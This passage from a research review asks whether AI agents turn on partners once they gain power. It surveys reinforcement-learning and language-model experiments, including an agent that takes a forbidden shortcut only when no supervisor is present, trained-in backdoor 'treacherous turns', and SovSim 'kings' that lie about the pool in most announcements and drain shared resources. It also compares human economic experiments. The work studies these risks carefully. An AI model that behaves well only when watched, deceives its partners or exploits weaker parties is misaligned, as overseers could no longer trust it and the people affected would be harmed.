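Ashcraft and colleagues also used Absent Supervisor, a simpler game from Google DeepMind. The agent walks to a goal and can save time by crossing a forbidden square, but it receives a heavy penalty for this if a supervisor is present. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. When the supervisor appeared in a random half of the training episodes, the agent learned to take the long way round under supervision and the short cut otherwise, and did so without error. It met both situations regularly from the beginning, so it didn't have to abandon a settled habit to discover that the short cut worked better when unsupervised. The supervisor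 is present or absent for the whole episode, so the game has no switch partway through a run.

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded this work as part of TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors that make an AI system misbehave in response to a particular trigger. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the same result. No treacherous turn arose naturally in the environments the team tried, although the rewards favored one. The team could, however, easily train one in. Ashcraft and two of the three co-authors on the earlier paper also worked on the report, so it is not independent confirmation. The programme spent little time on games with several learning agents, so the shopkeeper never had a chance to learn from what L did.

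An agent that learned to betray during training is poor evidence about how power affects a cooperative agent. It responds to the bow of light as it would to any other trigger. It might betray even if the bow had stopped working, whereas an agent that understood its position would go back to delivering crystals. Ashcraft and colleagues did not find a true treacherous turn, but they suggest that different environments and rewards may yet produce one.

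### Nothing equivalent with language models

No published experiment appears to give a language-model agent a weapon or another stronger action partway through a run and then compare its behavior before and after. This is a serious gap because language models have read about overseers, punishment and betrayal, which gives them knowledge that Trazzi could not supply. With that knowledge, a language model could work out what a new weapon is worth before firing it.

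The closest study is *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026). In its game, five language-model agents each receive 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally, so an agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each one it contributes. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens ends the round with 13.6 more than if it had contributed them all, and the other agents end up with less.

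One agent can be the manager. It sees what everyone contributed and can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment. Each token spent removes 3 from the target, so a manager can spend 5 tokens to remove 15 from a worker who contributed nothing, which is more than the worker gained by not contributing. Nobody can fine the manager, so the others can only contribute less or, in some versions, vote for someone else.

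In one version the manager role passes to a different agent every round, and in another the group votes on who holds it every five rounds. An ordinary worker can therefore gain the power to punish partway through a run. But the main results compare whole groups under different kinds of manager, not the same agent with and without the role. They don't show whether a worker that had contributed 20 tokens kept doing so after becoming manager.

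The vote-trading is more suggestive. When the manager's job came with a salary, five of the six models privately offered favors in return for votes. Seyedin and colleagues could follow some of these deals to the end, and found that both sides kept only 18% of them. The manager broke 33%, and voters, who had gained no power, broke 39%. Some managers may have made a promise while they needed votes and dropped it once they had power. But sitting managers nearly always won re-election, so many of those who broke a promise probably already held the job when they made it.

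The study also offers evidence on how the weaker side responds to power. Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of its turns without a manager and in all of them with one. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to the threat of punishment, but the groups with managers could also send messages. In a separate comparison without managers, messages alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95%, so the manager may have added little. Each condition had only five trials, and contributing a single token counted as cooperation.

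Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, made a clean change partway through a run, but it removed a power instead of adding one. Ten simulated agents shared a renewable resource. They could inspect one another and, at some loss to themselves, fine anyone who took more than the group's limit. When the experimenters switched off the fines at step 15, cooperation gradually declined. The agents in this test followed fixed rules, although the study used language models elsewhere.

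These agents tended to copy whoever was doing better. If one agent's payoff exceeds another's by x, the second copies the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−δx)), where δ sets how strongly payoffs matter. Suppose δ is 1, overuse brings in 3 extra units, and a fine costs 5. An offender who pays the fine is 2 behind, and a neighbor has about a 12% chance of copying it. Without fines, the offender is 3 ahead, and the chance is 95%. Cooperation can therefore collapse without any agent deciding to exploit anyone. All the agents also lost the ability to punish at the same time, so none gained power over the rest.

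Language models do suddenly become safe from retaliation in the last round of a game whose length they know. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% of the time through round 9, but never in round 10. Its written reasoning also shifted from the words "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". In the shared-resource game of *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), Claude agents took 17.7 units more in the last of eight periods than their mid-game average. The increase was only 6 units when they still had to stay solvent in the final period.

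These models stopped cooperating, or cooperated less, in the last round, when their partners could no longer respond. But they knew from the start which round would be last, and their partners were equally free to defect in it. A model that defects against an equal in the last round might treat a helpless partner differently.

A model would probably detect a change in power. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, the experimenters changed the opponent's strategy midway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and language models responded within a few rounds, at least as quickly as people.

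The forum post *Sketching out a minimum environment to demonstrate the Treacherous Turn* calls for a small, safe setting where researchers could check whether a treacherous turn happens and test ways to prevent it. Much of what a language-model version would need already exists, because Borah has released the code and prompts for the shared-resource simulation. Another researcher could use them to let four equal agents settle into a routine and then make one of them king.

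## What people do when their partners cannot retaliate

*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) describes the human experiment behind Borah's simulation. Seventy groups of four undergraduates each played a single round for real money. Players did not know who was in their group, and the experimenters could not link choices to names, so no one could retaliate against a king who took everything.

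### One game described in two ways

In some groups of four, each member started with $10 and could pay any whole number of dollars into a group fund. The experimenters tripled the fund and divided it equally. Each dollar paid in brought 75 cents to every member, including the giver, so the giver lost 25 cents and the other three gained $2.25 in total. Each member ended with $30 if all four paid in everything, and with $10 if nobody paid in anything.

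Other groups started with a common pool of $120. Each member could withdraw up to $30 in steps of $3, but received only $1 for every $3 withdrawn, and the other $2 vanished. The members then shared whatever remained.

The two games have the same payoffs. Someone who pays x dollars into the fund keeps 10 − x and adds 3x to what the group shares. Someone who withdraws 30 − 3x from the pool receives a third of that, which is also 10 − x, and leaves 3x to share. For example, paying in $4 and withdrawing $18 both leave the person with $6 and the group with $12 more to divide. A player who cares only about how much each person ends up with should behave the same way in both games.

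Cox and colleagues ran three versions of each game. In the equal version, all four members chose at once. In the boss version, three "workers" chose first, and the boss saw their choices before picking from the same options. In the king version, the king also moved last but could take everything the three "peasants" had paid in or left behind.

The experiment had only one round, so nobody could retaliate in any version, even among equals. The equal groups still earned well above the $40 that four selfish players would have made. The experiment therefore shows what people do with a stronger action when there was never a threat of retaliation, but not what happens when that threat disappears.

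### What the kings took

The table gives the averages for the 19 king groups in each game. The earnings follow from the average choices and the payoff rules.

| | Fund | Common pool |
|---|---|---|
| Amount each peasant paid in (after tripling) or left | $15.84 | $13.41 |
| Amount the king took out of what the peasants had provided | $0.63 | $18.16 |
| King's earnings | $21.93 | $21.57 |
| Each peasant's earnings | $16.44 | $11.05 |

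The $18.16 excludes the $30 that any member could withdraw, so kings withdrew about $48 in total of the $70 they found in the pool. The $0.63 is also an average, in which some kings' gifts offset what others took, so it doesn't mean that kings left the fund alone.

Taking more than $30 from the pool earned the average king about $1.50 and cost the three peasants about $13.60 in total. This is exploitation by the earlier definition, though a very wasteful kind. Leaving $3 in the pool cost a king 25 cents and gave the peasants $2.25, so even a king who valued a peasant's dollar at just over a ninth of their own should have withdrawn nothing.

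More power may not have made anyone greedier. Bosses, who couldn't take from others, added $10.62 to the fund on average, again counted after tripling. Cox and colleagues point out that a selfish boss can do no worse than give nothing, while an equally selfish king can take. Suppose one person wants to give $20 and another wants to take $20. They would give $10 on average as bosses and a net average of zero as kings, though neither had become greedier. The difference between bosses and kings in the fund game could also be chance, since there were only seven bosses.

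In both games, the peasants, who had to move before a king, contributed or left significantly less than members of equal groups did. Some of the damage in the king groups therefore came from peasants who expected to be exploited.

### Why the description mattered

A king with a fixed concern for the peasants, like the weight w used earlier, would treat the two games alike. Cox and colleagues explain why real kings did not with a theory in which concern for others depends on how those others have behaved, judged against where everyone started. The fund starts empty, so any payment by the peasants is a favor to the king, while the pool starts full, so any withdrawal is a loss to him. The average king saw that the three peasants had already built up about $48 for everyone in the fund game, but had withdrawn about $50 in the pool game.

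Cox and colleagues found no significant tendency for kings to treat generous peasants better than mean ones within the same game, and their estimate leans slightly the other way. This weakens the explanation, because kings who were returning favors should have favored the generous peasants. Perhaps kings were instead more reluctant to take money that somebody else had paid in than money from a pool that nobody had paid for. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that the same power over the same amounts of money led to very different behavior.

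Total earnings were significantly lower in the pool groups with kings than in the fund groups with kings (p = 0.04). But Cox and colleagues doubled the number of king groups after they noticed a striking gap, and adding data for that reason weakens a borderline p-value as evidence. A later experiment with repeated rounds, reported in *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024), gives better support for the difference. Unequal power again did more damage in the common-pool version, which was also the only version where the people who moved first earned less than the powerful player who moved last.

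### A little power can be worse than none

*Less power or powerless?* (Handgraaf and colleagues, 2008) reports an exception to the pattern so far, in which less retaliation has always meant more temptation to exploit. In the usual ultimatum game, an allocator proposes how to divide some money, and if the recipient refuses, both get nothing. Handgraaf and colleagues modified the game to vary how much power the recipient had. As recipients lost power, allocators offered less, as the theory of retaliation predicts. But when recipients had no power at all, offers went up again.

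A hypothetical example shows why this is a problem for the theory. Suppose the sum is $10 and a refusal destroys only a tenth of each share. An allocator who tries to keep $9 still gets $8.10 if the recipient refuses, far more than the $5 from an even split. Removing the recipient's right to refuse therefore barely changes what a selfish allocator can get, and gives that allocator no reason to become more generous.

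Handgraaf and colleagues attribute the increase to allocators feeling responsible for a completely powerless recipient but not for a weak one. In the earlier notation, w seems to rise when the partner can do nothing. In this one experiment, allocators were kinder to powerless recipients than to weak ones, though Hume doubted that compassion for the powerless would last.

The recipients did not expect a nearly useless veto to lead to worse treatment. They preferred more power to less, especially when the alternative was none, because they thought power would bring them better offers. A weak player might therefore fight to keep such a veto even though it would be treated better without one.

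The kings' behavior in the pool game seems to contradict this finding. Peasants also had no power once they had moved, yet kings still took a lot from them. This may be because the peasants had already had a turn, and most had probably withdrawn something. People may feel more responsible for a recipient who has done nothing and can do nothing. Neither experiment tested this explanation, so it is a guess.

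Experiments that compare only full retaliation with none could miss the worst treatment. If artificial agents behaved like these allocators, they would treat partners worst when those partners could still object, but not effectively.

### Unequal power to punish

Some power advantages consist only of being able to punish more heavily. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010), groups of four contributed to a shared account and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. All four players could punish equally hard in some groups, while in others one strong player did more damage per unit spent than the three weak ones.

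Nikiforakis and colleagues controlled for the average punishing power in a group, so a strong player had less to fear than a member of a comparable equal group. For example, if each member of an equal group of four can remove 3 units for every unit spent, an unequal group with the same average might have one player who removes 6 and three who remove 2. The strong player then faces three punishers who each remove 2 units per unit spent, rather than 3. Strong players contributed about as much as weak ones, although a selfish strong player should contribute less. Strong players also punished more and earned more, and unequal groups cooperated as well as equal ones.

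A player who can punish more heavily than others has an advantage but can still help the group, since everybody gains when that player makes a free rider contribute. A king's right to take doesn't help the group in this way. This may be why unequal power was harmless here and damaging in the king groups, although the two experiments differ in other ways, including the number of rounds.

It is easier to see who is responding to whom when there are only two players. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, had 120 people play a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds, without telling them exactly when it would end. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 unit and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gained 3 and the other player lost 2. After each round, players could pay 1 unit to fine their partner. A weak player's fine took 1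 unit from the partner, and a strong player's took 4. Everyone played one game against a player of their own type and one against a player of the other type.

| | Cooperation with a weak partner | Cooperation with a strong partner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak players | 70% | 77% |
| Strong players | 78% | 84% |

A player who defects against a cooperator earns 3 instead of 1. A weak partner's fine reduces this to 2, which is still more than 1, so the fine alone doesn't deter defection. A strong partner's fine reduces it to −1. A strong player could therefore ignore a weak partner's fines, but the partner could also defect or sit out a round. Strong players still cooperated with weak partners 78% of the time, only six percentage points less than with partners who could fine them heavily.

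Even those six points may not be exploitation, because strong players may have cooperated less with weak partners partly in response to receiving less cooperation from them. Weak players cooperated less with strong partners (77%) than strong players did with each other (84%), and people in this game mostly responded to what their partner had just done. After defecting, they switched to cooperation 48% of the time if their partner had cooperated and 10% if their partner had defected.

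The fines show clearer signs of misused power. Strong players fined 9% of cooperative moves by weak partners and 5% of those by strong partners. Weak players sat out 19% of rounds against strong partners and 12% against weak ones. But when a strong partner fined them for defecting, they retaliated in 21% of the cases where they had the chance, by fining that partner after it had cooperated. Nobody did this to a weak partner. Bone and colleagues had predicted that weak players would rarely dare to retaliate.

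The same team repeated the experiment with another 120 people, who could choose how much to cooperate. The strongest fine was 6 units. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) reports that both strong and weak players again cooperated more with strong partners. Because each person faced both kinds of partner, these two experiments come closer to a mid-run switch in power than the experiments with bosses and kings do. But the players changed partners between games, so nobody gained power over someone they had already been cooperating with.

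### Judging artificial agents against people

An artificial king that takes part of what its partners leave is behaving normally by human standards. In the single-round pool game, a purely selfish king would have withdrawn the whole $70, and one with a modest concern for the peasants would have withdrawn nothing. People withdrew $48 on average. An artificial agent that emptied the pool in one round would be greedier than the average person, but in a game with many rounds, an agent that did this might also have misunderstood its own interests.

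The human average may combine people who took nearly everything with people who took almost nothing. A language model that took $48 in every run would match that average without behaving like many of those people. Researchers would learn more by comparing the full distribution of choices than by comparing averages.

The way a game is described matters as much as the size of the advantage. Borah's simulation uses only the common pool, the version in which people took far more, so its kings should be compared with the $48, not the $0.63. The fund version would be easy to add, since the payoffs can stay the same while the prompt changes. A model that took everything from the pool but left the fund alone would be sensitive to ownership or to favors, as people seem to be. Testing that model on only one of the games would make it look either ruthless or restrained, depending on the game.

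## A shared resource with one dominant language model

Borah's simulation repeats, for up to twelve rounds, the choice that human kings faced once. It follows GovSim, an earlier simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) in which all the agents are equal. In GovSim, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, see what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other scenarios use a pasture and a polluted river. Most models ruined the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs.

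Two replications in 2025 largely confirmed this. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) ran the fishery three times per model, and the same models passed and failed as in the original study. Of the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months and GPT-4o-mini lasted only one. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) found that models trained for reasoning did better than general models of similar size. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, later weakened the original claim that only the largest models succeed by finding recent small models that also sustain the resource.

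### The rules of SovSim

Borah calls the unequal version SovSim, short for Sovereignty over the Commons Simulation. It has the same rules as the fishery that opened the report, with a pool of $120 that doubles and a limit of $30 for ordinary members. A game lasts up to twelve rounds, and agents take money in multiples of $3. If less than $12 is left, the pool collapses and the game ends. The published prompts include the doubling rule but not the $12 rule, so an agent could not know that leaving $9 would end the game just as leaving nothing would.

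An agent that takes z dollars in a round earns

z/3 + (what remains after everyone has taken)/4.

The pool therefore pays every agent for the money left in it. Four agents that took nothing would each earn $30 per round, or $1,440 in total over the game. If each took the sustainable $15, each would earn $20. An agent that takes an extra dollar gains about 8 cents and costs each of the others 25 cents.

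The temptation is much stronger in GovSim, where an agent keeps all of every extra ton it catches and can try to catch the entire stock. This probably explains why equal groups of GPT-4o-mini lasted all twelve rounds of SovSim without talking, but only one month of GovSim. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in a version of GovSim with plenty of fish, and equal agents got through twelve rounds without anyone starving in only 52.5% of runs. SovSim's equal groups may therefore have done well partly because the game is easy.

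### One round in each version

The first three versions follow the human experiment. One has four equal "citizens", another has three "workers" and a boss with the same $30 limit, and the third has three "peasants" and a king with no limit.

Suppose the first three agents take $15 each, so that $75 remains. The table shows what happens next.

| Last agent takes | It earns | Each of the others earns | Next round's pool |
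|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $120 |
| $30 | $21.25 | $16.25 | $90 |
| $75 (king only) | $25.00 | $5.00 | none |

A king that empties the pool in round 1 earns $5 more than it would from an equal share, but loses eleven later rounds that could have earned it $20 each. If it empties the pool in round 12, it loses no later earnings because that is the last round.

In the fourth version, the king also sees the size of the pool before anyone else and announces it to the peasants. They see only the announcement, and their prompt warns them that it may be false. In one run, the king, played by GPT-4o, announced $100 when the pool held $120. The peasants took $9 each, and the king took $60 of the $93 that remained. The king earned $28.25, each peasant earned $11.25, and the pool shrank to $66.

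### How long the pools lasted

Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. The table shows the number of runs in which the agents were still playing in round 12.

| Model | Equal citizens | Boss | King | King who announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
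| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All models, out of 55** | **52** | **36** | **15** | **7** |

GPT-5's pools survived every run with equal citizens or a boss. They collapsed in every run with a king, after 3.8 rounds on average. The four agents in a king group earned $185 in total, less than the $231 that a single GPT-5 citizen earned on average.

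GPT-4o-mini did even worse. Its kings took $72.60 on average in the first round and left about $3, which ended all five games immediately. A king earned about $25 this way, while a GPT-4o-mini citizen earned $258 over twelve rounds.

DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with a king than the table suggests. Its two failed runs lasted ten or eleven rounds on average, so the agents sustained the pool for most of the game.

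In many runs, the agents emptied the pool in round 12, and such a run could still count as a survival. Equal groups of Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-4.1 and Gemini-3.1-Flash each earned $920, which is what a group earns if everyone takes $15 for eleven rounds ($880) and the full $30 in the last ($40). These agents had no power over one another, so taking a large amount in round 12 is poor evidence that power has changed an agent.

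The reported drop in survival depends on which models are included. Borah's conference abstract covers six models and reports that survival fell by up to 86.7% compared with equal groups. The longer paper adds five models and reports a drop of 87.3%. Both figures are averages across models for the harshest version, in which the king makes announcements, and survival fell by 100% for many individual models. The choice of models matters more in the boss version, where survival fell by 53.3% among the first six models, 12.0% among the five added later, and 34.5% overall.

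### What the dominant agents took

Borah measured the leader's share as the fraction that a boss or king took of what the others left behind, averaged over rounds. This share is 20% when all four agents take $15 each. A separate equality score is 1 when all four earn the same and 0.25 when one agent earns everything.

| Model | Boss's share | King's share | Equality, no leader | Equality, boss | Equality, king |
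|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 30% | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.960 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 35% | 15% | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 26% | 0.998 | 0.937 | 0.975 |
| o3 | 18% | 42% | 0.995 | 0.959 | 0.966 |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 38% | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 96% | 0.999 | 0.932 | 0.653 |

GPT-5's boss took about $30 in every round, and its workers cut back to about $9 each. Together they took $57, so the pool always refilled. The shrewd fisher at the start of the report follows the same plan. Based on these catches and the group's total earnings, the boss made about $293 and each worker about $216, compared with $231 each for equal citizens. These groups survived as often as the equal ones, so survival alone doesn't show the difference in earnings. The bosses played by DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral-Large-3 and Gemini-3.1-Flash also took more than an equal share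 in at least 85% of rounds, and their pools survived too.

GPT-4o's kings kept the pool from collapsing in every run, but they took advantage of their position. For eleven rounds, a king took about $20 a round and each peasant took about $12. In the last round, the king took about $75. A king made roughly $276 overall and a peasant $226, and about two-fifths of that gap came from the final round. GPT-4o citizens had earned $263 each, so the peasants lost far more than the king gained.

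The restrained kings played by Gemini-3.1-Flash ended up poorer than their peasants. If the three peasants earned the same amount, the equality score implies that each made about $241 and the king $192. The equality score alone does not show that the king earned less, because it measures only how uneven the earnings were.

The leader's average share can also be misleading. Llama-3.3-70B's kings took $60 of $75 (80%) in the first round and nothing in the second, when the pool collapsed, so their average share was 40%. That is only slightly above the average for GPT-5's bosses, whose pools lasted all twelve rounds. Across the eleven models, Borah reports that pools tended to collapse sooner when leaders took larger shares (a correlation of −0.86). Part of this correlation comes from how the share is averaged, because a king that empties the pool in round 1 has a share of 100% and no later rounds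 to lower it.

In the first round, o3's kings took $12.60 on average, GPT-4o's $17.40, GPT-5's $25.80, o4-mini's $28.80, Llama-3.3-70B's $60 and GPT-4o-mini's $72.60. Kings in the human experiment withdrew about $48 on average, so four of the six models took less than people did and the other two took 25% to 50% more. Borah concludes that GPT-4o behaves most like people, but this compares the models' full withdrawals with a human average of $18.16 that leaves out the first $30. Even when both figures are full withdrawals, the comparison is loose, because the people were playing a single round and the models knew that eleven more could follow.

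### A limit on the leader's catch

The main difference between a boss and a king is the boss's $30 limit. Across the first six models, pools lasted 8.23 rounds on average with a boss and 4.53 with a king. Borah matched the runs into 30 pairs, and the pool lasted longer with a boss in 22, equally long in 7, and shorter in 1. The published averages for the other five models were also higher with a boss, at 10.9 rounds compared with 5.5 for a king.

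The limit made the pool last about eight rounds longer for GPT-5 and six for Llama-3.3-70B, but only one for o3. GPT-4o's pools lasted all twelve rounds with or without the limit, though its agents earned more on average with a boss ($271) than with a king ($238).

A limit can't keep the pool from running out if the workers don't adjust. If three workers keep taking $15 each and the boss keeps taking $30, the pool falls from $120 to $90 and then to $30, and the workers' next catch empties it. GPT-4o-mini's pools lasted only 4.4 rounds with a boss.

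The king and boss conditions also differ in more than the leader's options. The peasants know that the king may take everything, and GPT-5's peasants took more than an equal share on 64% of their moves, compared with 8% for its workers. The king's prompt also includes the phrase "the sovereign right" to describe its power to take any amount, and the boss's prompt doesn't. So although groups last longer under a leader with a limit, it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the leader's own restraint.

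### False announcements

When kings could announce the size of the pool, they gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds (93.9%). This rate covers the first six models, and GPT-4o and o3 account for 83 of the rounds because their pools lasted longest. GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B never gave the true figure. o3 gave it in 4 of 43 rounds, and o4-mini in 3 of 6.

When five of the six models gave false figures for the pool, the figures were usually too low, which gave peasants a reason to take less and leave more for the king. GPT-4o's false figures were wrong by $17 on average and o3's by $44. o4-mini made three false announcements, each wrong by $120, telling the peasants that a full pool was empty. GPT-4o-mini overstated the size of the pool, which makes little sense as a way to get more for itself.

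The prompt encouraged these lies by telling the king that the announced value "does not need to match the true pool value" and asking it to explain its "strategy for this announcement". A model might reasonably treat bluffing as part of the game, so the 93.9% is weak evidence of whether it would lie to partners without such permission. The peasants had some protection in the first round because their prompt gave the commons' value as $120. One o3 peasant noticed the contradiction when its king announced $80.

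For the first six models, the announcements had a clearer effect on how the pool was divided than on how long it lasted. Average survival fell from 4.53 to 3.83 rounds, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). The leader's average share rose from 56% to 65%, and earnings became less equal. These results exclude Gemini-3.1-Flash, whose pools lasted twelve rounds with an ordinary king and three with a king who could make announcements.

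Grok-4.1's groups had the most unequal division. They scored 0.25 for equality and earned $40 in total, so the king must have taken the entire $120 and the peasants nothing. Each citizen in Grok-4.1's equal groups had earned $230.

### Neutral names and random variation

A model told that it is a king might simply act like a king in a story. To check this, Borah reran the king version with "Agent D" in place of the king and "Agent A" in place of the peasants. GPT-4o-mini still ended all five games in about one round, and its leader took 98.3% of what was left. GPT-4o still sustained all five pools, and its leader's share was 30.0%.

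The test covers the most destructive and the most cooperative of the first six models. Testing GPT-5 would have been more informative, because its behavior changed so much between the boss and king versions. Those versions give the leader different titles as well as different limits, and nobody has tested whether the titles matter for GPT-5.

Borah also varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The main runs used a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the likeliest next word. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini played the equal and king versions again at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Every equal group survived. The king groups did as follows:

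| Temperature | GPT-4o: runs survived | GPT-4o: king's share | GPT-4o-mini: runs survived | GPT-4o-mini: king's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 5 | 30% | 0 of 5 | 96% |
| 0.3 | 5 of 5 | 28% | 0 of 5 | 87% |
| 0.6 | 4 of 5 | 36% | 0 of 5 | 93% |
| 0.9 | 4 of 5 | 33% | 0 of 5 | 94% |

Raising the temperature made GPT-4o slightly less reliable and didn't help GPT-4o-mini. The difference between these two models therefore doesn't depend on the temperature, but the other nine models were tested only at temperature 0.

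At that setting, a model usually gives the same answer to the same prompt, so repeated games may be near copies, and five runs can provide much less evidence than five independent games would. All five of Gemini-3.1-Flash's king groups earned $916, and all five of Gemma-3-27B's earned $40. Gemini-3.1-Flash's perfect record with a king may therefore reflect a single success repeated five times. Borah's significance tests treat each run as an independent observation, so their p-values probably overstate the certainty of the results.

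### What the design leaves out

In every SovSim group, one model plays all four parts, so the results can't show how a GPT-5 king would treat GPT-4o peasants, or whether a generous king from one model could calm fearful peasants from another. Mixed groups can behave very differently from uniform ones. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents in GovSim, it overfished in the first month, then listened to the others and cut its catch. The fishery lasted all twelve months in those groups. With four GPT-4o-mini agents and one DeepSeek-V3 agent, it collapsed almost immediately.

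SovSim's agents can't talk in this way, apart from the king's announcements. They also can't fine anyone, vote a leader out or form an alliance. The peasants can punish a king only by taking more themselves.

Other simulations suggest that having a leader is not harmful in itself. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added leaders to GovSim. The leaders wrote a policy for the group and saw everyone's catch, but had no right to take more than the others. Groups with elected leaders lasted 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. How long a group lasted also depended heavily on the leader's instructions. In simulations with a six-round limit, GPT-4o groups lasted an average of 5.8 rounds under a permanent leader told to value the group's gains, 1.1 under one told to put itself ahead of the group, and 1.9 without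 a leader.

Rehm instead let one agent pass laws without a vote, including laws that expelled other agents. When the lake could not feed all five agents, groups with this "dictator" avoided starvation for all twelve rounds in 15.0% of runs, compared with 2.5% under majority voting. The difference could be chance, but the results don't suggest that the dictator made things worse. Neither study gave the leader a larger catch limit, so neither contradicts SovSim's results for kings.

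SovSim's largest gap for this report's question is that no agent gains power during play. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues did make a change partway through, letting four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months and then adding a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit. With the newcomer, 33.3% of runs lasted all twelve months, compared with 53.3% in ordinary groups. In one run, the newcomer caught a large amount at first and then reduced its catch after the others talked to it. But the newcomer had the same fishing rights as the other agents and had never cooperated with them before.

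## Exploitation, miscalculation or fear in the shared-resource results

A king that empties SovSim's pool in the first round loses nearly everything it could have earned, so the collapse alone doesn't show that it exploited anyone. One way to tell exploitation from a mistake is to calculate what a purely selfish king would do and compare that with what the models' kings do. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) similarly judges overuse by language-model agents against two calculated benchmarks, one for a planner acting for the whole group and one for self-interested users who give varying weight to the future.

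### What a selfish king should do

Suppose each of the three peasants takes $12 from a full pool of $120 and leaves $84. A king that takes z dollars then earns

z/3 + (84 − z)/4 = 21 + z/12.

If it takes all $84, it earns $28 and the game ends. If it takes $24, it earns $23, and the remaining $60 doubles back to $120. The table compares some plans over twelve rounds, assuming the peasants keep taking $12 each.

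| King's plan | King earns | Each peasant earns |
|---|---|---|
| Take $84 in round 1 | $28 | $4 |
| Take $24 for eleven rounds, then $84 | $281 | $213 |
| Take $15 for eleven rounds, then $84 | $273 | $238 |
| Take nothing in any round | $252 | $300 |

Causing an early collapse is therefore a poor way to exploit the peasants. A selfish king does best by holding back for eleven rounds and then taking everything, so eleven rounds of restraint don't show that a king cares about its peasants. Even a king that wanted to beat the peasants by the widest margin should wait, because it would finish $68 ahead of each of them instead of $24.

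The king doesn't need much patience, either. In the formula for a grim trigger, T is 28, R is 23 and P′ is zero, because an empty pool yields nothing. The threshold is 5/28, so a selfish king should preserve the pool if it values the next round at least 18% as much as the present one. The peasants don't have to punish the king for emptying the pool, because doing so would also end its own income.

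How much a selfish king should take depends on what the peasants leave. If they take $18 each, $66 remains, and the king can take only $6 if it wants the pool to refill. The king then earns $17 a round and each peasant earns $21. Over eleven rounds, the king earns $187 and each peasant $231, close to the $192 and $241 that Gemini-3.1-Flash's kings and peasants earned over the whole game. A selfish king might therefore have acted much like these kings, who looked generous because they ended up poorer than their peasants.

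None of the selfish plans is best for the group, which earns the maximum of $1,440 when nobody takes anything. Yet that group would score zero on Borah's efficiency measure, which compares the total a group takes with $720, or $60 a round for twelve rounds.

The score comes from GovSim, where agents benefit only from the fish they catch, not from those left in the lake. In SovSim, it penalises restraint. GPT-5's equal citizens scored a perfect 1.000 but earned $925 between them, less than the $1,052 earned by GPT-4o's, who scored 0.809. A low score can also reflect a damaged pool. Gemma-3-27B's citizens scored 0.663 but earned only $694, far less than they would have earned by using a full pool so lightly.

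### GPT-4o's last round

GPT-4o's kings came close to the selfish plan. One of Borah's charts shows them taking about $20 a round before the final jump to about $75, but Borah elsewhere describes a king that took about $15, probably in a different run. The kings took more than an equal share in 63.3% of rounds, plus or minus 44 points. With five runs of twelve rounds, both numbers are possible only if three kings exceeded an equal share in every round and two did so in one round each.

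A king that takes $15 when it could safely take $24 gives up 75 cents a round, or $8.25 over eleven rounds, while each peasant gains $2.25 a round. Although this might be a small kindness, a fixed level of concern for the peasants doesn't explain it well. A king that valued a peasant's dollar at more than a ninth of its own should take nothing in any round, including the last, and a king that valued it at less than that should take the full $24.

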